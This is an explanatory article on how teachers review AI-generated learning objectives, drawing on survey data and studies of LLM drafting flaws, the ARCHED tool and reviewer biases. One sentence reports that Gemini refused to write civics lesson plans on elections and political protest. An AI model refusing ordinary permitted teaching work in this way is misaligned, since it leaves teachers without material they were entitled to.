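# Teacher control over AI-generated learning objectives and course materials

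## Learning objectives, course design and the reviewing teacher

A learning objective states what students should be able to do after a lesson or course, in a form that a teacher can assess. Many universities call this a "learning outcome". Teachers used to write objectives themselves or take them from a curriculum. Many now ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can turn a one-line request into a list of objectives, a lesson plan or the outline of a whole course. Usually the model produces a draft and the teacher accepts, rejects or edits it. How much control this gives the teacher depends partly on what objectives do in a course, because many other decisions are based on them.

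### What makes an objective usable

The University of Colorado Boulder's *Learning Outcomes*, a guide for its instructors, pairs weak objectives with stronger ones for the same material. For a biology lesson, the weak objective is that students will "understand cell division", and the stronger one is that they will "diagram the stages of mitosis and explain their significance". A teacher can check whether a diagram shows the stages in order, but can't observe understanding directly. The stronger objective could still be tighter. In *Guidelines for Integrating actionable A-SMART Learning Outcomes into the Backward Design Process*, Kiyan Tsunami, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2024) advise one action per objective, which would separate the diagram from the explanation.

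Much of a learning objective's difficulty depends on its verb. Bloom's taxonomy orders cognitive tasks in six levels. A committee under the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom published it in 1956, and researchers revised it in 2001. The examples here are Boulder's.

| Level | What the student does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recalls facts | List the stages of mitosis |
| Understand | Explains an idea | Summarise the causes of World War I |
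| Apply | Uses knowledge in a new situation | Apply Newton's laws to design a simple machine |
| Analyse | Takes material apart to find relationships | Analyse demographic trends in voting patterns |
| Evaluate | Justifies a judgement | Critique the ethical implications of gene editing |
| Create | Produces something new | Design a marketing plan for a startup business |

Sorting objectives into these levels takes more judgement than the table suggests, since some verbs fit more than one level. "Design" appears in two of the rows. *Fostering Research Integrity through Training* classified the objectives of four EU-funded training projects by what each objective seemed to aim at, because "explain" could belong to understand or analyse, and "relate" to understand or apply. A verb from the right list is therefore weak evidence that an objective is at the right level.

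Another common checklist, SMART, came into teaching from management, according to *Integrating Sex and Gender into an Interprofessional Curriculum*, the proceedings of a 2018 summit on health education. The letters stand for specific (who will do how much of what, and how well), measurable (the teacher already knows how to assess it), achievable with the time and resources at hand, relevant to the students' stage and subject, and time-bound. Kiyan Tsunami and colleagues add an A at the front for an action verb. In their model objective, taken from surgery, the student places a simple interrupted suture in a simulated wound within 10 minutes and scores at least 8 out of 10 on a marking scheme. Few school lessons need that much precision, and Tsunami and colleagues warn against objectives that prescribe too much.

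Someone who does not know the class could judge whether a learning objective is specific and measurable, but whether it is achievable and relevant depends on what the students already know and how many weeks of term remain.

### From objectives to tests and lessons

Backward design is a planning method that Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe set out in their 1998 book *Understanding by Design*. The teacher first decides what students should be able to do, then what evidence would show that they can do it, and only then plans the activities. If the objective is to diagram mitosis, the evidence might be a drawing on blank paper, and the lesson might have students sketch cells from microscope slides. A multiple-choice quiz on the names of the stages would not show whether students can draw them.

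Education researcher John Biggs reached a similar design from theories of how people learn, and named it constructive alignment in a 1996 paper, *Enhancing teaching through constructive alignment*. It is "constructive" because students build knowledge through their own activity, and "alignment" means that the objective, the activity and the assessment should share the same verb. In a later review, *Constructive alignment in university teaching*, Biggs gives the example of an educational psychology course whose students must solve a classroom discipline problem using a theory of motivation. They practise by solving the problem in a case study, and the teacher then assesses how well they solved it.

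Biggs came to the method through his own evening course for working teachers. He was teaching them psychology and testing how well they understood it when he noticed that they had enrolled to make better decisions in their classrooms. He replaced the assignments with portfolios showing where psychology had improved their teaching, and received the best student ratings of his career. Beyond his own case, the evidence in his review is mostly favourable but uneven. Many reports rely on users' own judgement, and one of the studies with data, Hodinott's on biology teaching, found higher-level outcomes but also more work for staff and students.

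Jervis and Jervis criticised the method in 2005 as a return to behaviourism because it fixes outcomes in advance, and Hil complained in 2012 that teaching to such outcomes makes teaching rigid. Biggs answers that teachers write the outcome statements themselves, alone or in a committee, so they decide the level and can choose open-ended verbs such as "design" or "hypothesise". This is a good answer as long as teachers do choose the verbs. When a language model proposes them, the answer holds only to the extent that teachers review them. A poor choice of verb also affects the rest of the course. If "list" stays in the objective, well-aligned lessons and tests will have students practise and produce lists.

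### How a model drafts and what a reviewer can do

Developers build a language model by training it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A teacher's prompt might give the topic, the age of the class, the number of objectives and the Bloom level. The model continues from that prompt one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each from the likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce different objectives. Some tools first fetch curriculum documents or search the web. The result usually looks like an objective because the training text contains many of them. Facts about the class can shape the draft only if the teacher or the tool supplies them. The sample prompt from Kiyan Tsunami and colleagues therefore has blanks for the audience and its level. With it, a teacher asks the model to assess an existing objective against each A-SMART criterion, describe a real-world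 use and, where necessary, write a revision. Tsunami and colleagues still tell teachers to review the replies critically, checking for cultural misfit and for student needs that the replies don't address.

A review point is a step at which AI output cannot go forward until a person acts on it. Software designers also call it a human-in-the-loop checkpoint. Usually the person has four options:

- **Accept** sends the draft on word for word. The click looks the same whether the teacher has read every line or none.
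- **Reject** removes the draft and leaves a gap, which the teacher may or may not fill.
- **Edit** keeps some of the model's wording and replaces the rest. It is the only one of these actions that puts the teacher's own words into the material.
- **Regenerate** asks the model for another draft, with or without new instructions. The new draft needs review as much as the old one did, and a teacher who does not say what was wrong is drawing again from the same pool.

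Some tools produce several objectives at once and let the teacher keep only the good ones. This practice, called selective curation, is the basis of ARCHED, a research tool for course design.

### Being able to intervene, intervening, and improving the material

Instructional control is the teacher's power to decide what to teach, at what level and in what order. She must have this power in practice, and buttons in the interface are not enough to give it to her. Suppose a teacher asks for objectives on cell division and gets "List the stages of mitosis", though her class learned the names last year. If the software pauses to let her change the objective before it builds a quiz, she is able to intervene. She has intervened once she changes "list" to "compare" and adds a second type of cell division. The intervention is useful if the new objective suits the class better than the old one did.

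Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Anyone can check whether teachers are able to intervene by trying the software. Researchers can use logs to measure how much teachers actually intervene, often as an edit rate, the share of AI drafts or content blocks that a person changes before use. It is harder to establish whether the changes are useful, because someone has to compare the material before and after the change or see what students learn from it. Researchers can also plant known flaws, called seeded errors, and calculate the detection rate, the share of flawed items that reviewers identify as flawed. This measures only whether reviewers spot a problem, and a teacher may find an error and replace it with another.

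A teacher can produce a high edit rate by spending an hour on rewording that doesn't improve the objective, or by replacing a sound verb with a vague one. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, because the log entry is the same whether a teacher studied a good draft and rightly left it alone or never looked at it.

A teacher who approves AI-generated material without checking it, or who checks it but defers to it, may be showing automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Its causes range from workload to misplaced trust, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, a biology teacher who knows that meiosis, not mitosis, produces four daughter cells might still hand out an AI-drafted worksheet that confuses the two. An omission error is failing to notice or do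 something because the system did not flag it. A model asked for a unit on cells might return six objectives but none on using a microscope, which the curriculum requires. A teacher who would have included that objective when planning from scratch might approve the six without noticing the gap.

The buttons are poorly suited to omission errors, because a teacher can't reject an objective that isn't on the screen. Not every error a teacher misses is due to automation bias, either. A teacher who had never learned how mitosis and meiosis differ might have made the same mistake without AI, so a study that attributes errors to the AI draft needs to measure how teachers do without one.

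### How many teachers plan with AI

Gallup ran the latest large US survey with the Walton Family Foundation. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports that 59% of K-12 educators (kindergarten to the end of secondary school) used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year. Utecht (2026), in *AI Gave Teachers Time Back. Who Gets to Keep It?*, adds that Gallup surveyed 1,952 educators in July and August 2026, and that use ranged from 67% among people in their forties to 46% among those aged 60 and over. The question covered adaptive learning systems as well as chatbots, so some of these users may never have asked a model for a lesson plan.

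Figures for planning itself are lower. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 US teachers in April and May, 62% had used AI for their work. Of those users, 69% had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials, and 52%, or roughly a third of all teachers, had used it to write or plan lessons and units. Regular use is less common. Of all teachers, 8% said they used AI every day in a typical school week for planning, preparation or administrative work, and 44% said they did not use it for these tasks at all that week.

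In England, too, more teachers have used AI than rely on it. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports on surveys by Teacher Tapp, an app that questions teachers daily. Its questions on AI in November and December 2025 drew about 8,000 to 10,000 replies. Among teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, 54% used it for lesson planning, but only 14% of all teachers had used it to plan their most recent lesson, 13% in part and 1% completely. Wespieser takes this as a sign that teachers use AI as a starting point and not as a replacement for professional judgement. That may be right, but "in part" could mean anything from one borrowed quiz question to a plan the teacher hardly changed.

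Growth in US teachers' use of AI seems to have slowed after a steep rise. RAND, a research organisation, found that a quarter of English, maths and science teachers used AI for planning or teaching in 2023–24. For 2024–25, Malek Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* reports Gallup's finding that six in ten teachers used it for any work and 37% used it at least monthly to prepare to teach. The 59% for the following year is practically the same, and Langreo's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) also reports that educators' use held steady over the past year. The surveys' questions and samples differ too much to establish an exact trend. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found 85% for 2024–25, compared with Gallup's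 six in ten. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that wide, so the two surveys probably counted different things as use.

Schools mostly leave teachers to decide how carefully to check a draft. In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Malek Ash and Senseman report that 18% of the 2,069 US public school teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had formal guidance from administrators on using AI, 48% had only informal guidance and 34% had none. The need to check also deters some teachers from using AI. Among the non-users in Wespieser's English data, 35% believed that AI would save them no time because they would have to check what it produced.

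## What language models get wrong when they write learning objectives

Some flaws in an AI-drafted objective are obvious from its wording. A teacher can see others only if she knows the subject, reads the whole list, or remembers something about her class that the draft doesn't mention. Suppose she teaches 14-year-olds and asks a chatbot for objectives for a three-week unit on cell division. The syllabus requires students to look at dividing cells under a microscope. The invented draft below has one flaw of each kind, roughly from easiest to hardest to see.

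| Draft objective | Flaw | What the teacher needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand why cells divide | Unmeasurable verb | The sentence itself |
| 2. Analyse mitosis by labelling its stages on a diagram | Wrong cognitive level: labelling only takes recall | The sentence, and the level she wanted |
| 3. Explain how a cell copies its DNA during prophase, the first stage of mitosis | Factual error: the copying finishes before mitosis begins | Knowledge of biology |
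| 4. Compare mitosis with meiosis | Wrong order: students only meet meiosis in objective 5 | The whole list |
| 5. Describe how meiosis halves the number of chromosomes | None | |
| 6. Critique two research papers on drugs that stop cell division | Poor fit: these students have never read a research paper | Knowledge of the class |
| (Nothing on using a microscope) | Missing objective | The syllabus, or her own plan for the unit |

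The order depends on the reader. A biologist would catch the prophase error immediately, while a physics teacher covering the unit might approve it and work on the verb in the first objective instead. But someone who doesn't know the class or the syllabus can't spot poor fit or a missing objective, however often they reread the list.

### Wording

Bad wording was already rare in 2023 when the prompt was good. *Harnessing LLMs in Curricular Design* (Sridhar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on a university course about building AI into software. The researchers explained in their prompt that an objective needs a behaviour, the conditions for performing it and a standard of performance, and they included 30 examples. They asked for five to ten objectives per module or project and got 127 in all.

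Every objective GPT-4 wrote in the study began with an action verb. Eleven used more than one, and a teacher could split these in two. For example, one asked students to evaluate computer vision models and develop strategies for improving them. Some objectives were too vague. One had students build a simple model "using Python libraries", and naming a single library would have made clear what they had to learn. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so these counts are mainly of historical interest. The study also had no human-written objectives for comparison.

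Two years later, the same group compared generated objectives with ones instructors had written, in *A Comparative Study of AI-generated and Human-crafted Learning Objectives in Computing Education* (Doyle, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025). The generated objectives matched the course goals about as well as the instructors' did and were comparably measurable and relevant, but some were not specific enough and some were not achievable. The study used only two evaluators, which is few for judgements this subjective.

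Newer models may even write goals that meet formal criteria better than most people's do. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) compared 1,410 personal goals, some written by people for themselves and others by a language model. A second model scored them on the SMART criteria, and the AI-written goals averaged 4.69, against 3.70 for people's own. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap, 4.29 against 3.06. However, personal goals are not learning objectives, and an experienced teacher would probably be a tougher comparison.

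### Cognitive level

The University of Saskatchewan's *Writing Learning Outcomes using Generative AI* warns teachers to look out for "explain" where they want students to "contrast". But reviewers don't always agree on an objective's Bloom level. Sridhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the two lowest levels in conceptual modules and the higher ones in projects, and its objectives mostly matched the request. Three graduate students then sorted the objectives into the six levels. Their average agreement was only 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the only choice was between the lowest two levels and the upper four, agreement between the students' majority vote and an automatic classifier was higher, at 0.62. So reviewers can probably tell recall from project work, but may well disagree over whether an objective is at "apply" or "analyse".

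When the prompt doesn't name a level, models have tended towards recall. Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, asked ten local history teachers how they would prompt a chatbot for a lesson plan. Most of the teachers suggested short, broad requests. In August 2024 the researchers therefore gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot two simple prompts for each of the 53 standards in Massachusetts' eighth-grade civics curriculum, one asking for a lesson plan and the other for a "highly interactive" one. They collected 310 plans with 2,230 activities. (The count is 311 in a summary for general readers by Trust and Maloy, in *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*.)

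The researchers assigned each activity a Bloom level according to what students would actually do. Many activities that used the verb "analyze" only required students to explain or apply something. The second objective in the cell division draft has the same flaw. Overall, 45% of activities were at the remember level, 21% at understand, 24% at apply and about 10% at the three higher levels. Asking for a highly interactive lesson made little difference. In Gemini's plans, it cut the share of remember-level activities from 61% to 43%, but create-level activities stayed at 8 or 9%. The higher-level work in Gemini's plans was mostly in the optional extension activities, 85% of which reached the higher levels, compared with 9% of activities in class.

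The models in this study (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Copilot of the time) are now well out of date. Trust and colleagues also counted activities rather than objectives, and had no teacher-written plans for comparison. Some recall is normal in any lesson, and the warm-ups and teacher presentations in these plans generally counted as remembering. It is also unclear whether inexperienced teachers do better. In *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), ten social studies teacher educators rated AI-generated plans above those of trainee teachers.

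Newer models seem to have the same tendency, although the evidence is weak. Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, asked five chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a one-hour lesson plan on the electromagnetic spectrum, using three prompt formats. Most verbs in the objectives were at the "remember" or "understand" level, and none were at the "create" level. But the study covered only 15 plans, and software assigned the levels from the verbs alone. Liu also dates the plans to June 2025, before some of the models were released. The review *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* cites eight studies that found a tendency towards simple, recall-level items, but also many studies in which the materials could match the intended level.

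Trust and Maloy advise teachers to state in the prompt which Bloom levels they want. This probably helps, but models can fail to reach a level even when the prompt defines it. Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Tools Transform Low-Demand Math Tasks?*, gave 11 AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, six undemanding maths tasks and a guide to four levels of cognitive demand. The tools had to raise each task to the third level, where students use a procedure in a way that helps them understand the idea behind it. Trained experts judged that the tools succeeded 64% of the time.

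Some rewrites did not make the task demanding enough. One task asked for the decimal and percentage equivalents of 1/2 and 1/4. Magic School, a tool for teachers, changed the fractions and added instructions to use long division, explain the work and draw a picture. The experts called the additions "window dressing", because students could still complete the task by following a set method. Other rewrites were too demanding. Coteach, a tool for maths teachers, turned a true-or-false question comparing 4/100 with 4/96 into a seven-step project about school gardens, in which students had to find a general rule and invent a problem of their own. Half of ChatGPT's rewrites were also too demanding. Both kinds of rewrite look more demanding than the original task, so a teacher who had asked for something harder could easily approve either.

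### Facts and order

Liu found no factual errors in the 15 physics plans. Powell and Courchesne, in a 2024 study that Liu reviews, found errors and invented resources in ChatGPT's science plans for first-graders. Accuracy may have improved, but Liu's software mainly checked constants, equations and named concepts against reference values. It might not have detected a process placed at the wrong stage, such as DNA copying in prophase.

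There are also signs of errors in a smaller model. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) had AI tutors prepare students for the GRE, an admissions exam for US graduate schools, and let the students dispute the answers to practice problems. With GPT-5.4 mini, students disputed about 11% of the answers in the maths section. Students can be wrong too, so the actual error rate may be different.

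The evidence on how well language models order material is mixed. Doyle and colleagues' evaluators often judged the generated lists better ordered and less repetitive than the instructors' own. Dornburg and Davin, whose work Liu also reviews, found that the activities in ChatGPT's foreign-language lessons didn't become gradually more demanding. Both can be true, because a list can follow the usual order of topics without the work getting any harder. The right order also depends on the course. "Compare mitosis with meiosis" could reasonably come first if the class had studied meiosis the term before.

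### Fit with the class

An objective can be clear, correct and at the requested level, and still be wrong for the students. Brandeis University's *Learning Objectives* recommends replacing "knowing about the French Revolution" with making an argument about its causes that engages critically with at least three other historians' interpretations. The new objective is specific, measurable and suitable for a university course, but too hard for most 12-year-olds. Simplifying objectives can also cause problems. *A Practical Guide for Supporting Formative Assessment and Feedback Using Generative AI* (2025) shows ChatGPT rewriting biology objectives in student-friendly language, and notes that a teacher might want to keep terms such as "inheritance" and "protein synthesis" because the class is about to learn them.

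Asking a model whether students can achieve an objective is not a reliable check. In *Evaluating Course Learning Objectives with Generative AI using SMART criteria*, Butt, Anwar and Kardgar (2025) gave GPT-4 course descriptions and 30 objectives from public syllabuses in subjects such as programming and engineering design. GPT-4 rated 29 of the 30 as achievable. Two curriculum design experts, who each reviewed 15 of the objectives, judged only 19 achievable in total. A course description may include little about what the students already know or how much time they have. The study is small and GPT-4 is old, but a newer model given the same description would have no more information about the students.

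The teacher can supply some of that information, and models can use it well. In StudentBench, the models received each student's mistakes on a 27-question test and planned a lesson around them. Separately, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 pairwise comparisons of AI-generated plans, judging among other things whether each plan covered relevant concepts and put the right ones first. They had clear preferences, and Anthropic's Opus models did especially well. In the tutoring sessions, students with AI tutors gained about as much on average as those with human tutors.

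This is good evidence that a model can plan for a student when a recent test has measured that student's needs. It doesn't show how many of the plans were good enough to use unedited, because the tutors only picked the better of two. Northcutt and colleagues also had an easier task than a class teacher in one respect, since they planned for one student and one fixed exam at a time, while a teacher may have thirty students at different stages and no recent test results for any of them.

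Lesson plans written by language models don't always follow the details in the prompt. In *A comparison of lessons planned by different publicly available Large Language Models*, Meixner, Tristram and colleagues had experts rate three plans for teaching the basketball layup, one each from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Of the 84 median ratings (28 criteria per plan), 64 were "acceptable", the middle of a five-point scale. But the experts commented that some plans disregarded requirements in the prompt, such as the time available or the number of students. A teacher can check those two requirements in seconds, but she may not if she assumes the model has followed them.

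### Missing objectives

A few gaps are obvious. Gemini produced no plans for seven of the civics standards, including ones on elections and political protest, and it answered the election prompts by saying it couldn't help with the subject. Most of the gaps that Trust and colleagues describe are much harder to see. For a standard on equal rights regardless of race, gender or disability, ChatGPT wrote a plan that left out the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and named no activist for women's or disability rights. A teacher who didn't know this history well could read the whole plan without noticing the omissions.

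Across all the plans, the researchers found multicultural content in 144 activities, or 6%. Trust and Maloy's summary gives this as 6% of lessons, but the share of lessons could be far higher. The average plan had about seven activities, so the 144 could be spread over nearly half of the 310 plans. Reasonable teachers will also disagree about how many activities should include such content. A reviewer has to decide that something belongs in the unit before she can notice that it is missing.

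The physics plans had smaller gaps. Liu counted the omission of an expected equation or constant as an error, and some plans left out the speed of light or Planck's constant. Whether an omission matters depends on the course. Students need Planck's constant to calculate the energy of a photon, but not to put the types of radiation in order.

### How better models change the reviewer's task

Better models will probably remove the flaws at the top of the cell division table first. Measurable verbs and correct biology are the same for every class studying the topic, so developers can improve them for everyone at once. But whether these students have ever read a research paper is specific to one school. A tool that fetches the syllabus might well add the missing microscope objective, but no document is likely to record that half the class missed last week's lesson on chromosomes because of a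 school trip.

When drafts had obvious faults, a teacher could improve them just by proofreading, and a clumsy first objective was a warning to read the rest carefully. With a clean draft, she gets no such warning and has to compare it with the syllabus and what she knows about the class. This takes more thought than fixing a verb, and she has to stay alert for errors that are increasingly rare.

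A teacher also can't assume that a tool's weak points will stay the same. Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, asked Gemini to judge the cognitive demand of 12 maths tasks in October 2025, and again seven weeks later, after Google had updated the model. Gemini judged seven tasks correctly each time, but three of its correct answers had become wrong and three wrong ones had become correct. Coteach fell from nine correct answers to six over the same period. Adding two worked examples for each level of demand to the prompt brought Coteach back to nine and Gemini up to eight. With only 12 tasks, these totals are rough, and Gemini's gain is a single task.

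## Choosing among generated objectives

Many AI planning tools turn a short prompt into a whole course at once. The selective curation tool in *ARCHED* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) generates objectives first and has the educator choose among them before it moves on to assessments.

### How ARCHED works

1. The educator sets the grade, the subject and a Bloom level, such as "analyse".
2. A component called the Learning Objective Generation System writes several objectives to fit those settings.
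3. A second component, the Objective Analysis Engine, works out the Bloom level of each objective and comments on its structure.
4. The educator selects the objectives she wants, adjusts their wording or asks for new ones, and can repeat this until she is satisfied.
5. Assessments based on the selected objectives are meant to follow.

Suppose a biology teacher asks for objectives on cell division at the "analyse" level, and one option is "Analyse mitosis by labelling its stages on a diagram". If the analysis engine works, it classifies the objective as "remember" despite the verb, and the teacher sees that this isn't the level she asked for. She can drop the objective, ask for another, or change "labelling its stages" to "comparing the chromosomes in two of its stages".

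Educators can also upload their existing objectives and have the model analyze them, according to *Human-Centered Framework for AI-Assisted Instructional Design* (Hargis, 2025), a commentary on the tool. In the main workflow, however, the model writes the objectives and the teacher chooses which to keep. The assessments are based on the objectives she keeps, so they will share any gap in her selection unless someone notices it later.

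### What the evaluation found

Li and colleagues tested the analysis engine and the generator separately and asked two experts for comments. They did not evaluate the assessment stage.

For the analysis engine, they used 120 existing objectives from computer science education. An education expert and the engine each assigned a Bloom level to every objective, and Li and colleagues measured how well the two agreed with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

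kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

"Weighted" means that near misses get partial credit, in this case 0.8 compared with 1.0 for an exact match. The result was high, at 0.834 (95% confidence interval 0.771 to 0.891), but partial credit makes it hard to tell how often the engine was exactly right. For example, if credit fell by another 0.2 for each further level and all six levels were equally common, the engine could have reached 0.834 with exact matches on only about two thirds of the objectives.

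ARCHED's engine did best on "remember" and "create", the two ends of the taxonomy, and tended to confuse neighbouring levels. People also find neighbouring levels hard to tell apart, as Sridhar and colleagues' graduate students did, so a second expert might have agreed with the engine much more or much less. The test shows that the engine can usually classify an existing objective much as one expert would, but not how well it assesses objectives from ARCHED's own generator, which is its main purpose in the tool.

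To evaluate the generator, one expert rated 30 ARCHED objectives and 30 human-written ones from computer science, maths and physics on five criteria, without knowing which were which. ARCHED's average was slightly lower on all five criteria, but none of the differences were statistically significant. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance, but small samples also often miss real differences. The result is therefore not evidence of equal quality, although Hargis describes it as "effectively matching human quality".

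With 30 objectives in each group and a correction for five comparisons, this test had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. If the gap were that large, a randomly chosen human-written objective would beat a randomly chosen generated one about three times in four. The test would usually have missed a gap half that size. To show that the two groups were equivalent, Li and colleagues would have had to decide in advance how small a difference doesn't matter, and then collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger. They would also have needed more than one rater to separate the quality of the objectives from one person's taste. And because the expert rated each objective separately, the ratings can't show whether a set of objectives covers the whole course.

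One of the two experts who commented on the tool said that selecting objectives "helps maintain instructional control". This is a reasonable opinion, but Li and colleagues did not measure what teachers do with the list, including how many options they read or whether they notice that an objective is missing.

*Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development* (Faraji, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2025), a larger user study, lacks the same data. In it, 20 educators drafted course outlines with three different interfaces, one of which had ready-made buttons for changing the outline and generating new topics. Educators rated that interface's workload at 2.25 on a seven-point scale and its usability at 86.75 out of 100, compared with 3.30 and 69 for a copy of the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Each educator had first spent about half an hour on a reference outline in their own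 subject. Comparing it with the later outlines could have shown which topics they gained or lost by working with AI, but the paper reports only workload and usability.

### What selection can fix

Suppose a course needs 10 objectives and the model generates 12. The course needs 8 of these, and the other 4 are wrong, too easy or off the syllabus. Two measures from search engine research describe the quality of such a list. Precision is the share of listed objectives that the course needs, here 8 out of 12. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of needed objectives that the list contains, here 8 out of 10.

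| What the teacher does | Objectives in the course | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 12 | 12 | 8/12 (67%) | 8/10 (80%) |
| Removes the 4 bad ones | 8 | 8/8 (100%) | 8/10 (80%) |
| Removes 3 bad ones and, by mistake, a good one | 8 | 7/8 (88%) | 7/10 (70%) |
| Removes the 4 bad ones and writes the missing 2 | 10 | 10/10 (100%) | 10/10 (100%) |

Perfect selection makes precision perfect but doesn't change coverage, because removing objectives can't supply the two missing ones. Imperfect selection can lower coverage. The teacher can write the missing two herself, rewrite two of the objectives she rejected, or ask for another batch. Another batch only helps if she knows what to ask for, or if the missing objectives happen to appear and she recognises them.

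Shiksha Copilot is a lesson-planning tool for public schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. Subject specialists called curators reviewed AI-generated objectives before the tool generated lesson plans from them, and often found the objectives superficial (Varuvel Dennison et al., 2025, *Shiksha Copilot*). For a lesson on the reflection of light, the model generated basic definitions but nothing on how images form or on the types of mirror. In one example, the curators rewrote three AI-generated objectives and added others, bringing the total to seven. If they had only been able to choose among the generated objectives, they would have had at most three.

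Instructional control also includes the level and order of teaching. ARCHED gives the educator some control over the level before the model writes anything, which is more than she would have if she chose from a finished list. But she may then see only the levels she requested, so a teacher who asks for "apply" objectives for the whole unit is unlikely to find a good "evaluate" objective among the options. Selecting objectives doesn't put them in order, so a teacher who keeps the list's order has let the model determine it.

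### How well people select

There appears to be no experiment on teachers choosing among generated objectives. The closest is probably in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), where university students wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and the researchers had designed the other four to be flawed, for example by citing an invented theory or recommending irrelevant data.

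In one group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. They accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones, which raised the share of sound suggestions from 50% to only about 55%. Of these students, 31% accepted all eight suggestions. In another group, which could accept everything at once, 32% did so. Asking for a separate decision on each suggestion evidently didn't make students more selective.

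Tao and colleagues warn against treating these rates as estimates for real use, because real suggestions contain far fewer flaws. The activity was also ungraded, and teachers know their subject better than students do. Still, the rates show how selection can go wrong. A teacher who chose at these rates from the 12 objectives would keep 6 or 7 of the 8 good ones and 2 or 3 of the 4 bad ones. The time she spent choosing would raise precision only from 67% to about 71%, and coverage would fall from 80% to about 65%.

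How well people select also depends on the kind of flaw. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. By analogy, teachers would probably notice a vague verb more often than an objective that doesn't suit the class.

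Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Some participants only had to mark it as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct one. The second group rejected slightly fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A teacher who rejects an objective may likewise have to write a replacement, which gives a busy teacher a reason to accept the original.

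### Anchoring and defaults

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea one sees, and it is easiest to measure with numbers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. On average, they moved about halfway towards it. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the AI's estimate may be better. But a teacher who opens a list of generated objectives before thinking about the unit hasn't first formed a view of her own, as the participants had.

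With a list, the greater danger is that the teacher stays within its topics. The best evidence for this predates language models. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. The diagrams had branches for causes such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for "all other problems". When a diagram left out a major cause, people should have given "all other problems" more weight, but they were "quite insensitive" to what was missing.

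A later study of the same effect, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. An experienced teacher would probably notice more of the gaps in a list than a new teacher would, but not all of them.

The position of an option can matter too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people hard questions and the two answers that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked as most likely. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had answered incorrectly. People tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The participants were members of the public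 answering questions with a single right answer, so the effect may be weaker for teachers, who know the subject and can keep several objectives.

Preselected options make it even easier to go along with the list. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends selecting the first option by default where it makes sense, so that people can reach their goals "without reading through every option". This is good advice for a music app but not for a review point, where the purpose is to read the options. Defaults can have large effects on important decisions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a well-known experiment in which people were more likely to be organ donors if enrolled by default than if they had to sign up, and a similar experiment on green energy.

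Suppose a tool generates 12 objectives, 4 of them bad. If it ticks all 12 in advance, a teacher who does nothing includes the bad ones. Leaving the boxes empty is the better design because the teacher must tick each objective to include it. However, nearly a third of the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment accepted everything, even though they had no preselected answers.

### AI analysis of AI-generated options

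ARCHED's analysis engine could help a teacher notice that "analyse" is the wrong label for a labelling task. But the engine and the objective generator both run on models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family, so they may well make the same mistakes. If the generator classifies a task as analytical just because the objective uses the verb "analyse", the engine may do the same, and the teacher will see a favourable report on a flawed objective.

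Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models. When one model was used to mark the answers of others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family.

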